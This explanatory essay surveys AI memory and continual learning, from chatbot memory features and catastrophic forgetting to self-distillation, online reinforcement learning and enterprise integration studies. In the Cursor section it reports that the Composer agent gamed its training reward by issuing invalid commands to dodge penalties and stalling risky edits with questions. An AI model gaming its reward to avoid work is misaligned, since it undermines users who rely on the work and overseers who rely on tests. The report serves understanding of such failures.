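ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, mostly saved things when the user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version released in June 2026, in which a background process writes a memory from past chats and updates it over time, so "going to Singapore in July" later becomes "went to Singapore". Users can read and correct a summary of the memory, but OpenAI warns that the summary may not include everything the memory can draw on. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall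 and Better Personalization*, factual recall in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% to 82.8% in a year, and ChatGPT now follows 71.3% of preferences, up from 55.3%.

Claude saves memories during the conversation as short files, one per topic, which users can read, edit and delete. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who explains once how their team defines its metrics, and Claude then uses those definitions in every quarterly presentation. Ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, share this memory, but only when Cowork runs in the cloud. Each project also has its own memory, and on paid plans Claude can search old chats.

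According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, administrators can switch memory off for everyone, but they can't switch it on for an employee or read what it contains. What Claude remembers from a finance director's ordinary chats therefore doesn't reach the director's colleagues. In most organisations created before 31 October 2026, memory stays off until each employee turns it on, so if Claude seems to forget everything, the cause may be a setting that takes a minute to change. If a company limits how long it keeps data, Claude may delete any memory that nobody has updated within that time, including rules that are still correct.

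Gemini, Google's assistant, remembers key details and preferences from past chats by default. According to Google's help pages, it can also draw on the user's standing instructions and connected apps. A newer tool imports memories from other companies' assistants. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". For example, the bicycle editor's log would contain "dislikes background" but not the six paragraphs.

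All three products mainly store facts about users and their preferences. OpenAI's stated goals for memory are to carry context forward, follow preferences and stay up to date, and they don't include getting better at a job.

### Whether text can carry skill

Patel uses the example of a saxophone lesson to argue that written instructions can't replace practice, and some of this evidence supports him. Summaries tend to drop instructions about how to work, rules lose the reasons behind them, and the editor's taste in jokes never became a rule. Following a rule is a separate difficulty. An experienced assistant writes "e-bike" without thinking, while the agent has to find, read and apply the rule every time, along with a growing list of others.

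However, a great deal of office work is already text, and a model can imitate past reports and emails without an explanation of what makes them good. Notes can also include programs. Zhang and colleagues' playbooks contain ready-to-run code, and a script that reconciles two accounts preserves that skill completely, because it can be run without knowing how to reconcile them. Models are also getting better at writing notes. Epoch AI saw this in the board game, and the difference between GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in how many rules their summaries dropped suggests the same trend.

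The experiment by Tablan and colleagues is a rough test, because two models of very different ability used nearly the same notes. Without memory, Sonnet 5 solved 24.8% of the bank tasks and Mistral Large 6.4%, a gap of about 18 points. With notes written by Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5 reached 49.5% in its fourth round and Mistral Large averaged 28.9%, a gap of about 21 points. The notes helped both models by a similar amount, so the gap did not close. This is what one would expect if notes supply missing information but the ability to use it well comes from the model. However, these notes covered a bank's procedures, which are much easier to put into words than an editor's taste.

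## Updating a model's weights from its own work

If better notes don't make a weak model much better at using them, a company might try updating the model's weights. The wholesaler could collect each day's reports and the finance director's corrections and train the agent on them overnight. By morning, the agent might handle recalled kettles correctly without looking anything up. Karpathy had something like this in mind when he compared training to sleep. Few companies do it, partly because it is hard to do without damaging the model and partly because of the cost of running it.

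### What goes wrong overnight

Training on an example changes the weights, W, by a simple rule:

W ← W − η∇ℓ(W)

ℓ is how badly the model predicted the example, ∇ℓ is the direction of change in the weights that would worsen the prediction fastest, and η is the size of the step. The rule uses only the current example. But the weights that affect how the model treats kettles also affect its French and its arithmetic, so a step that helps with one can harm the others. In ordinary training, developers mix examples of every subject, which repairs the damage as it occurs. A day of sales reports contains no such mixture, so training on it can cause catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of abilities the model already had.

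In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights a thousand trivia facts, one after another, to measure how much it would forget. Its score on unrelated questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A company could reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new ones, but the model would have more old examples to retrain on the longer it worked, and customers don't usually have the developer's original training data.

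One job also provides very few examples. The director should only have to mention the recall once, but Lin and colleagues filled each training step with 64 paraphrases of a single fact. Researchers call the amount a learner gets out of each example its sample efficiency. Patel puts models at about a millionth of human sample efficiency during training, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026. He also compares reading with training. When the model Llama 3 70B reads a token, it adds about 320 kilobytes to its working memory. Its developer trained its 70 billion weights, of 16 bits each, on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves

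(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

That is about 35 million times less. These figures measure storage, not learning, and much of the working memory is probably redundant. Still, the comparison fits the common experience that a model can use a remark right after reading it but needs many repetitions to learn it through training.

The company also has to know which behaviour to reinforce. A correction about kettles is unusually clear feedback. More often, nobody comments on a report, or a customer leaves six months later and there are many possible reasons. In a programming exercise, a developer can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same task from the same starting point and see which attempts work. Patel calls such tasks "grindable" and points out that nobody can rerun a court case or an election this way. Even online shopping is hard to practise like this, because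 Amazon would block a thousand agents using the same checkout page.

### A separate model for every customer

Even if the training works, the wholesaler's own model will be expensive to run. Providers save money by handling many customers' requests together, so that each pass through the weights serves all of them. According to StationLM's summary of an essay by Patel, an efficient batch for one large model, DeepSeek V3, is more than 2,400 sequences. A wholesaler with 24 requests at a time would fill 1% of that. LoRA helps because customers can share the main model and keep only their additional weights separate, but earlier research that Lin and colleagues cite found that LoRA learns less as well as forgetting less. The additional weights also work only with the model they were trained with, so the wholesaler has to train again when the developer releases a better one.

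Training a model on its own work makes it harder to keep information confidential, even inside the company. The company can lock or delete a file that records a supplier's secret discount. But if the discount is in the model's weights, anyone who uses the model might be able to get it out with the right question, including employees who aren't supposed to know it, and it is hard to be sure the discount has been removed.

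Frequent weight updates would also make testing harder. A developer that releases a few models a year can spend weeks checking each one for dangerous behaviour. If 10,000 customers each trained their own model every night, they would produce 10,000 untested models a day. Automatic tests could catch some of the problems, but somebody would have to decide what to do with the models that failed.

### Changing a few hundred slots

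Lin and colleagues' own method, sparse memory finetuning, deals with forgetting by changing as few weights as possible. They replace part of one layer of the model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a tiny share. To teach a fact, they run paraphrases of it through the model, count which slots it uses, and give slot i the score

score(i) = (c(i) / Σc) × log((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

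where c(i) is how often the fact used the slot, Σc is the total for all slots, B is a sample of 1,000 batches of ordinary text, and b(i) is how many of those batches used the slot. Search engines have long used the same kind of formula to find the words that distinguish one document from others. A slot that every batch uses gets a score of zero, since log(1001/1001) = 0, so the training leaves it alone. Then they train the 500 highest-scoring slots and freeze everything else.

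The model learned the trivia at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on the unrelated questions fell by only 11%. Some facts needed fewer than 500 slots, and changing 25 was enough to teach it that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna. In a second test, the model learned from Wikipedia articles cut into 1,824 pieces, and again forgot much less than with the other methods.

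Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a company could put all of these facts in a searchable file. They want agents to become better programmers with experience, which a file may not achieve, but they didn't test this. Their model also had the memory built in from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory to already trained models and again reports minimal forgetting, though the balance between learning and retention depends on the task.

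Jessy Lin now works on the problem with Dan Biderman at a company called Engram. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they propose applying the training methods that made models good at mathematics and code to each company's own material. Biderman still wants to keep notes. He says people need their sticky notes but also come back to work the next day with some new intuition about where to look.

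### Self-distillation

A model often does better when it can see a good example. Self-distillation trains it to do equally well without the example. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as both teacher and student. The student sees a request, x, and writes an answer. The teacher sees the request and an expert's answer, c, and at each word of the student's answer, it produces its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then reduces the difference between the two:

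L(θ) = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

Here π_θ(·|x) stands for the student's probabilities, π(·|x, c) stands for the teacher's, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Swapping the two distributions in the KL term worked better in practice. The student is trained on its own answers rather than the expert's wording, so the rest of its behaviour changes less.

Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to answer chemistry questions, choose the right software tool and reason about medical cases, one after another. The model kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary training on the experts' answers, it began losing each skill as soon as it moved on to another. It lost some of its general ability with self-distillation, but less than with ordinary training.

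They also taught it about natural disasters that happened after its original training.

| How the model got the information | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

The first row suggests that training an agent on raw transcripts of its day's work is unlikely to help much. The last row matters more to an employer, because even the best training only came close to how well the model did when given the right article. Training might still be worthwhile, since real searches don't always find the right article, but for facts it adds nothing that good access wouldn't.

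The method depends on how well the model learns from what is in its context window. Compared with ordinary training, it did worse on a model with 3 billion weights, 4 points better on one with 7 billion, and 7 points better on one with 14 billion, so it might do better still on the far larger models that companies use. It takes about four times as long as ordinary training. It also causes the student to sometimes begin an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. All the examples came from experts, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

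Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replace the expert's answer with feedback, which is closer to how people learn at work. In one example, a model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The model then rereads its own program with the feedback in its window. Each token yₜ gets the credit

Aₜ = log(π(yₜ | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎))

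where f is the feedback and y₍<ₜ₎ is everything the model wrote before that token. The credit is negative if the feedback makes the token look like a mistake, and here this happens mainly at the part of the program that includes n. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked down the whole program, which is the weakness Karpathy complained about. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model revises its work after a critique and then trains to produce the revised version the first time.

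Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming problems, and its score rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method needed a quarter as many attempts to reach 41.2%. However, the final test used the same problems as the training, with half of the automatic checks held back from training, so this is mostly evidence that the model learned to solve those problems. Its average score on tests of other abilities fell only from 43.5% to 42.4%, but creative writing fell from 13.7% to 11.1% while general knowledge improved slightly. The drop in creative writing would matter to a company that uses the same agent to fix code and draft newsletters. Neither research team checked whether the model still refused harmful requests.

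Self-distillation can't easily teach a lesson that the model misses even with the feedback in its context window. If the wholesaler's agent has the correction about kettles in its window and still subtracts the toasters, the teacher makes the same mistake as the student. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, the student eventually overtook the original teacher because the two improved together, but those experiments used problems whose answers a computer could check repeatedly.

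### Models that write their own training material

Students who rewrite a lecture as notes usually remember more of it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model do something similar. It reads a passage, writes a list of things that follow from it, and trains on the list:

θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

where θ is the old weights, θ′ the new ones, SE the material the model wrote (its "self-edit"), and SFT ordinary training on that material. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop repeats this with several versions of the material and trains the model to write more like the version that led to the best answers.

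Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage raised this only to 33.5%, and training on the model's first attempts at notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop it reached 47.0%, slightly more than when it was trained on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. The model got noticeably better at writing notes to train on, but it still missed more than half of the fairly easy questions, most of which it could have answered with the passage in its context window.

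Zweiger and colleagues did nothing to prevent forgetting. When they taught the model one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although it never collapsed. The outer loop is also slow. Each version of the notes takes 30 to 45 seconds to train on and test, so a round with 50 passages and five versions of each would take two to three hours if they ran one at a time. Each passage also needs a set of questions with known answers, which office emails don't have, though the model might be able to write them.

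### Training while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, update the weights while the model is still reading. Normally a model looks back over everything in its context window before producing each new token, so long texts are slow. Theirs looks back only about 8,000 tokens. For anything earlier it relies on training, with an update after every batch of b tokens (about a thousand):

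Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − (η/b) Σ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers the tokens in the batch, and ℓₜ is how badly the model predicted token t. To limit forgetting, the updates change only certain weights in the last quarter of the layers, and each of those layers has a frozen part that preserves older knowledge. The researchers included this whole process in the original training so that the model would start from weights that respond well to such updates.

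With 3 billion weights and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted what came next slightly better than one that could look back over the whole text, and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at recalling details. It found a passcode hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model that could look back. A model with the same short view and no such training found it 7% of the time, so the updates didn't help with recall. This suggests the weights absorbed the general drift of the text but very little of its exact content, which an accounts clerk needs. The model also goes back to its starting weights for each new document, so the method would have to change before the model could retain anything until the next day.

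### Learning from live use

Outside language models, training of this kind has come closer to real work. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 versions of a product. The models had to learn each new version without forgetting older ones still in production, and Bosch's machines generate too much data to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. But the task was one narrow prediction repeated for years, and an office agent doesn't have such regular work to learn from.

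Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that is nearly as narrow. It suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on these reactions, using more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

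0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is relative, programmers accepted about the same number as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement, then, came from leaving out suggestions that nobody wanted. GitHub trained a similar feature on editing sessions from volunteers among its own staff, and found that a small amount of good data was better than a large amount of less carefully chosen data.

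Cursor's Composer model, which does larger jobs, learned to exploit its reward in two ways during training. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the amount of editing was falling and changed the reward.

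The tests that Cursor runs before each release may not catch an agent that has learned to avoid work. The gains so far are modest. In one comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Feedback usually arrives within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but clearer because users will be judging finished work.

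### Patel's plan for 2027

In his June essay, Patel argues that experience from live use has to go back into the weights in general, not just for features like Tab. Amodei instead proposed varied practice in advance and longer context windows, but Patel objects that a working memory that grows with every user and every day will become unaffordable. He also thinks compression helps people understand, citing savants who can remember tables of random numbers for years but struggle with metaphors. But compression can lose details, as when Tandon and colleagues' model compressed its reading and lost the passcode. An agent would probably need both trained intuition and a good filing system, as people do.

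Patel also considers the present arrangement wasteful. He estimates that developers use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, which does almost nothing to improve the model, even though its real mistakes show up in users' work. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

He imagines an agent at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, self-distillation transfers what it learned into the weights. This solves part of the feedback problem, because the teacher provides guidance on every word and nobody has to score each step. But a thumbs up for the week would also approve mistakes the user hadn't noticed. If the agent deducted the kettles on Tuesday and the director didn't read that page, the agent might learn to deduct them every time.

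Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which the agent builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. The system EfficientZero did this with Atari games. After two hours of real play, it would probably beat a human beginner who had played for just as long, because it had also played many more games in simulation. An office would be much harder to simulate. Jackson and colleagues found it easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and a simulated finance director would need to have the opinions that the agent was trying to learn.

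### Forgetting as a curable problem

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks continual learning shouldn't need a special name because all learning is continual. In October 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed discussed their new venture, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They want to build agents that learn from their own experience rather than from human data. They argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so every approximation of it has to keep changing. If so, Patel's dreaming would be a poor substitute for real work, and training models for jobs in advance would always leave something out. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Hübotter and colleagues' results suggest that this criticism is too sweeping, at least for programming, where a model can learn a good deal from problems that a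 computer checks, though the criticism is more convincing for the director's opinions.

Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network to random values so that it always has fresh capacity for new material. The algorithm is mainly meant to stop networks from gradually losing the ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting. Fresh capacity alone doesn't protect old knowledge, though Sutton may well have more in mind than this one step. Lin and colleagues' 11% result shows that forgetting can be greatly reduced, but in a model with 1.3 billion weights that was learning simple facts. Oak Lab is aiming for a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

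Researchers who train more conventional models disagree about how much depends on this. In September 2026 Patel asked three of them what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra described a future in which models do well at everything people turn into a benchmark or a practice environment, but never generalise fully to the real world, and continual learning remains unsolved. He thought this unlikely, since reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed but put more emphasis on models' poor judgement and their inability to check their own work well enough. He described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. This may be because users keep learning while the model doesn't, or because users need a month to find its weaknesses.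 Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought the answer depended on how far today's basic design is from the best possible learner.

### Copies that share what they learn

Patel suggests that copies of a model could pool what they learn in different jobs, which would give AI an advantage no employee has. He expects this to become the main way AI improves. Tab already works like this on a small scale, feeding every programmer's reactions into one model.

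Pooling works for Tab because all its users do much the same thing and give the same kind of feedback. For office work, the lesson from one company also has to be true at the next. Suppose 70 of 100 wholesalers deduct recalled goods from sales and 30 don't. A model that trains on all their reports, with nothing to tell it which company it is working for, does best at predicting them by choosing the probability of deducting, p, that minimises

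−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The answer is p = 0.7, so the model would deduct the goods 70% of the time, more or less at random, and be right in only 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). Training by reward would probably produce a model that always deducts them, which would be right at 70 companies and wrong every time at the other 30. Adding more companies wouldn't help. The model could learn both rules if someone supplied information on which company followed which, but then the wholesaler would again have to keep its notes up to date.

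Models can usefully pool knowledge that companies have in common, such as how to reconcile accounts or deal with an awkward piece of software. This could be very valuable, and live use would reveal problems that no developer had thought to create a practice environment for. But the returns should diminish. Patel himself has suggested, on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site, that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work and the next thousand rather less. Learning each company's own habits doesn't bring diminishing returns in the same way, because every company's habits are different, but those habits are no use to anybody else.

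Privacy limits pooling too. A business would be foolish to let a shared model train on its prices if competitors use the same model. Developers can restrict how much any single customer's data affects the weights, but this suppresses whatever is unusual about that customer, including most of its organisational context. Companies could instead share only general lessons, with names and figures removed. Someone would then have to check that a lesson such as "suppliers in this trade will usually accept less" doesn't reveal which company it came from.

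Developers have a strong incentive to persuade customers to share anyway. According to StationLM, Patel expects tension between customers and developers that offer their best models only in return for training data. He also expects learning to make customers less likely to leave. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, he pointed out that he can start a program with Codex and finish it with Claude Code, but that he would lose a lot by switching if one of them had been getting better at his work with every session. A wholesaler whose agent had learned about the kettles through training might lose that knowledge by changing developers, unless someone had also written it down.

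## What happens when companies supply the context

Writing down the rule about recalled kettles would protect the wholesaler when it changes developers, and it is also the simplest way to give an agent the rule in the first place. On what might be called the integration view, most companies could get good work out of existing models by doing this properly, without waiting for models that learn on the job. Amodei came close to this view when he pointed out that Claude Code can read a whole codebase before it starts. The argument has four premises:

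1. The knowledge a job requires is in the company's records, or somebody could put it there.
2. The company can give an agent access to it.
3. Models use the knowledge well once they have it.
4. Supplying it costs less than the agent's work saves.

Models fail many benchmark tasks even when they can access every necessary file, which casts doubt on the idea that they use the information they have. Companies' experience is relevant to all four premises, though companies seldom publish a proper comparison.

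### OpenAI's data agent

About 3,500 people at OpenAI use a data platform with 70,000 datasets, many of them nearly identical. One table of users might include people who weren't logged in, and another might leave them out, so an analyst who writes excellent database queries can still count the wrong people. In *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) describe the agent they built to answer employees' questions about this data. They warn that without context, even a strong model can get user counts badly wrong or misunderstand the company's internal terms.

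Their agent runs on GPT-5.2, and they gave it six layers of context.

| Layer | What it tells the agent | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names, how tables are related, and which ones people usually combine | The platform's records and past queries |
| Human annotations | What a table means and what to watch out for | Employees who know the subject |
| Code | How often a table updates and what it leaves out | Codex, which reads the programs that produce the table |
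| Institutional knowledge | Launches, outages, code names and official definitions | Slack, Google Docs and Notion |
| Memory | Corrections and other discoveries from earlier questions | Users and the agent |
| Live queries | What is in a table now | The agent, when the other layers are silent or out of date |

In one example, a user asks why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other software, fell in December. The agent answers that a logging fault had made the figures too low since 13 November. Somebody with only the usage table would have taken the drop for a real decline and perhaps started looking for a reason. The fault is an ordinary piece of organisational context, and OpenAI had a record of it.

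When a user corrects the agent, or the agent finds something that isn't obvious, it offers to save the lesson for that user or for everyone. Users can edit these memories later. The agent once couldn't pick out the data from a particular experiment because doing so required an exact string of text defined in another system. It couldn't have worked out that string by reasoning, but once the string was in memory, the agent could use it every time.

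Xu and colleagues measured the improvement on one question, which asked how many logged-in people had used ChatGPT's image generator on each of the last 30 days. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With memory and the same model, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds, at least 16 times as fast, so nearly all of the delay on that question was an integration problem.

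OpenAI also says that the six layers greatly reduced errors, but it gives no error rates. It could measure them with a set of questions and correct, handwritten queries that it already runs continually to catch changes that make the agent worse. Running the set with one layer removed at a time would show how much each contributes, and the errors left with all six would show how much of the shortfall the added context hadn't fixed. OpenAI also sells the tools it used to build the agent, so it has a reason to describe a success.

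They also learned that detailed instructions made the agent's answers worse, because questions that look alike often differ in ways the instructions didn't cover. The agent did better with general guidance and the freedom to choose its own method. This complicates the integration view, because the benefit of good integration probably depended on having a good model. A weaker model might not have chosen its methods well.

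Building the agent took little labor for a company of OpenAI's size. According to VentureBeat, two engineers built it in three months, and AI wrote 70% of the code. That is roughly 1,000 hours of work, or 17 minutes for each of the 3,500 users, which is less time than the agent's memory saved on the one question about images. This estimate excludes upkeep, computing costs, the time employees spent writing annotations, and everything OpenAI had done before. In ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, Emma Tang, whose team built the agent, explains that a simple design was enough because the underlying data systems were already strong.

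### Access across departments

Few companies start from such a good position. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 successful uses of AI in 41 organisations for *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, mainly by interviewing executives and project leaders. Only 6% had fully ready data. Among those whose arrangements they could assess, 59% had data scattered across different teams' systems, and 16% had it all in one place. But the companies that connected their scattered systems did as well as those with a single store. This favours the integration view, since connecting systems is usually much easier than merging them.

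Supplying context can be difficult when it is spread across teams, as it was at one maker of solid-state drives. When a customer reported a fault, engineers had to collect specifications, test libraries and logs from five or six places, each run by a different team, and the company allowed 40 hours for the task. Its first AI agents worked in demonstrations but failed in production, because the engineering department had built them for its own purposes, without coordination or shared standards. The head of AI then appointed an advocate in every department and persuaded the chief executive to make AI adoption an official company objective. After that, new agents gathered the material in under an hour, and the share of cases with complete data rose from zero to more than 95%.

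All the information was already on record, and the agents could reach it without a better model. The company needed someone with enough authority to get several teams to cooperate. However, these agents only collect the material, and the engineers still make the diagnosis. The case is therefore strong evidence about access but very little evidence of how well a model would use the same files to find the fault.

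Pereira and colleagues go further and write that "The difference was never the AI model." Their sample can't support this, because it leaves out companies whose projects failed because they needed a better model. They asked about earlier failures, and 61% of the projects had followed at least one, but the same companies later overcame those failures. They acknowledge that their sample is biased towards success.

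Their own figures also suggest a narrower conclusion, because the choice of model still matters for harder work. For routine work, such as sorting customer requests, 71% of the projects treated leading models as interchangeable, and none considered the choice critical. Once any leading model can do a job, the remaining problems are naturally about information and organisation. For advanced work, such as complex programming or checking compliance, only 18% treated leading models as interchangeable, and 35% considered the choice critical.

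### What sixteen programmers hadn't written down

Knowledge that nobody has recorded is harder to supply, and METR's best-known trial produced some evidence about it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

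Although the AI tools could search the code, several developers said that the models lacked knowledge that existed only in people's heads. One complained that AI behaved like a new contributor and made its changes in the wrong place. Another said that a certain line had to stay because of an unusual case of compatibility with older data, which the model had never seen and which was very hard to explain to it.

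Writing "keep this line for the old data" above the line would take ten seconds. In Collins's terms, this knowledge is only relational. But a project with a million lines of code may have thousands of such facts, and nobody knows which ones the next task will involve. The developer could tell the model about the old data only after realising that it mattered, and working that out may take more effort than writing the code.

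AI also slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well, which fits this explanation. They often found it useful on unfamiliar tasks. One developer estimated that a first attempt at a certain kind of automatic script would have taken three more hours without it. Another, despite years of experience, learned from the AI about a testing function in the project that they hadn't known existed.

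But Becker and colleagues didn't vary how much the models knew about the projects, so they couldn't measure the effect of the missing knowledge. That missing knowledge is one of five factors they found some evidence for, along with the size of the codebases, the developers' familiarity with them, too much optimism about AI, and the AI's unreliability. They call this part of their analysis speculative. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, but code can be unusable for reasons unrelated to a project's unwritten rules. A third group of tasks, in which the AI also had a maintainer's written notes, would have tested the integration view directly.

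METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| The 47 new ones | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers wouldn't take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot.

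Better models and harnesses may explain the change among the returning developers, though the evidence is weak. It seems unlikely that ten people wrote down the unwritten rules of their projects within a few months, but the tools certainly changed, since agents such as Claude Code came into wide use during 2025. The developers may also have become better at choosing what to give the AI. If better tools were the main cause, part of the original slowdown that looked like missing context came from models that were not yet good enough at inferring that context from the code.

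### The GenAI Divide

The most quoted figure about AI at work comes from MIT's Project NANDA. Its researchers concluded that 95% of organisations had no return on $30 billion to $40 billion of spending, and that only 5% of integrated pilots were making millions, according to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025). Estrada's *MIT report* (2025) described this in Fortune as 95% of pilots "failing". The researchers put much of the blame on tools that don't learn from feedback or adapt to their surroundings, which is close to what Patel had said a few weeks earlier.

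Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) based *The GenAI Divide* on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people from 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences. They called their findings preliminary, and the only reviewer they name is also one of the authors. The headline 5% would represent only two or three organisations if it came from the interviews, or about eight people if it came from the survey.

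The 95% figure also depends on what one counts. Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT* lists the stages for AI systems built for business: 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had one in production. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the system, so the failure rate would be 75% rather than 95%. A pilot with no measurable effect on profits may also have been worthwhile, for example if the tool saves everyone twenty minutes a day.

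Some of NANDA's other findings are evidence against its explanation that the tools failed because they didn't learn. According to Fortune (2025), workers at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had official subscriptions. The Law Gazette describes a corporate lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month consumer product to the $50,000 contract-analysis tool their organisation had installed. Consumer chatbots in mid-2025 could remember details about a user, but they didn't get much better at a job with practice either. If failure to learn had been enough to make the expensive tools useless, workers should have found the chatbots useless too.

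A more likely difference is that people with a personal chatbot decide when to use it, paste in the documents it needs and fix the draft themselves, so they supply the context by hand. This supports the integration view, but the employee has to repeat the work in every session, and nothing here suggests that a company could do it once for everybody.

Pereira and colleagues cite the same NANDA research to argue the opposite, that pilots fail because of poor integration and bad incentives rather than the models. Both readings are possible because either a model or its harness can cause the symptom these executives describe, and interviewing executives is not a good way to find out which one did.

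### Claude at Anthropic

Anthropic is about the most favourable case for AI at work. Much of its research takes the form of code and written results. Its staff know the models extremely well, and if a model lacks something, they can change the harness or train the next model differently. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, according to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of this research in August (the figure that impressed Patel), up from less than 1% in February. Both figures depend on how the company decides who led a piece of work.

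Most of the context must already have been available in February, since Anthropic already had its codebase and documents. Anthropic introduced much better models over the following months, including Claude Fable 5 in June, so the models are the more likely cause of such a rapid rise. But the harness will also have improved over that period, and researchers will have learned which projects to delegate and how to describe them.

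Small improvements can have a large effect on who leads, so the size of the rise doesn't settle the question. Suppose a project involves 50 decisions, and Claude leads it only if no human has to take over at any of them. If the chance of a takeover is 9% per decision, Claude leads 0.91⁵⁰ of the projects, or 0.9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two modest improvements combine.

| What changes | Chance of a takeover per decision | Projects Claude leads |
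|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 0.9% |
| A better model halves the chance | 4.5% | 10% |
| Better context halves the chance | 4.5% | 10% |
| Both | 2.25% | 32% |

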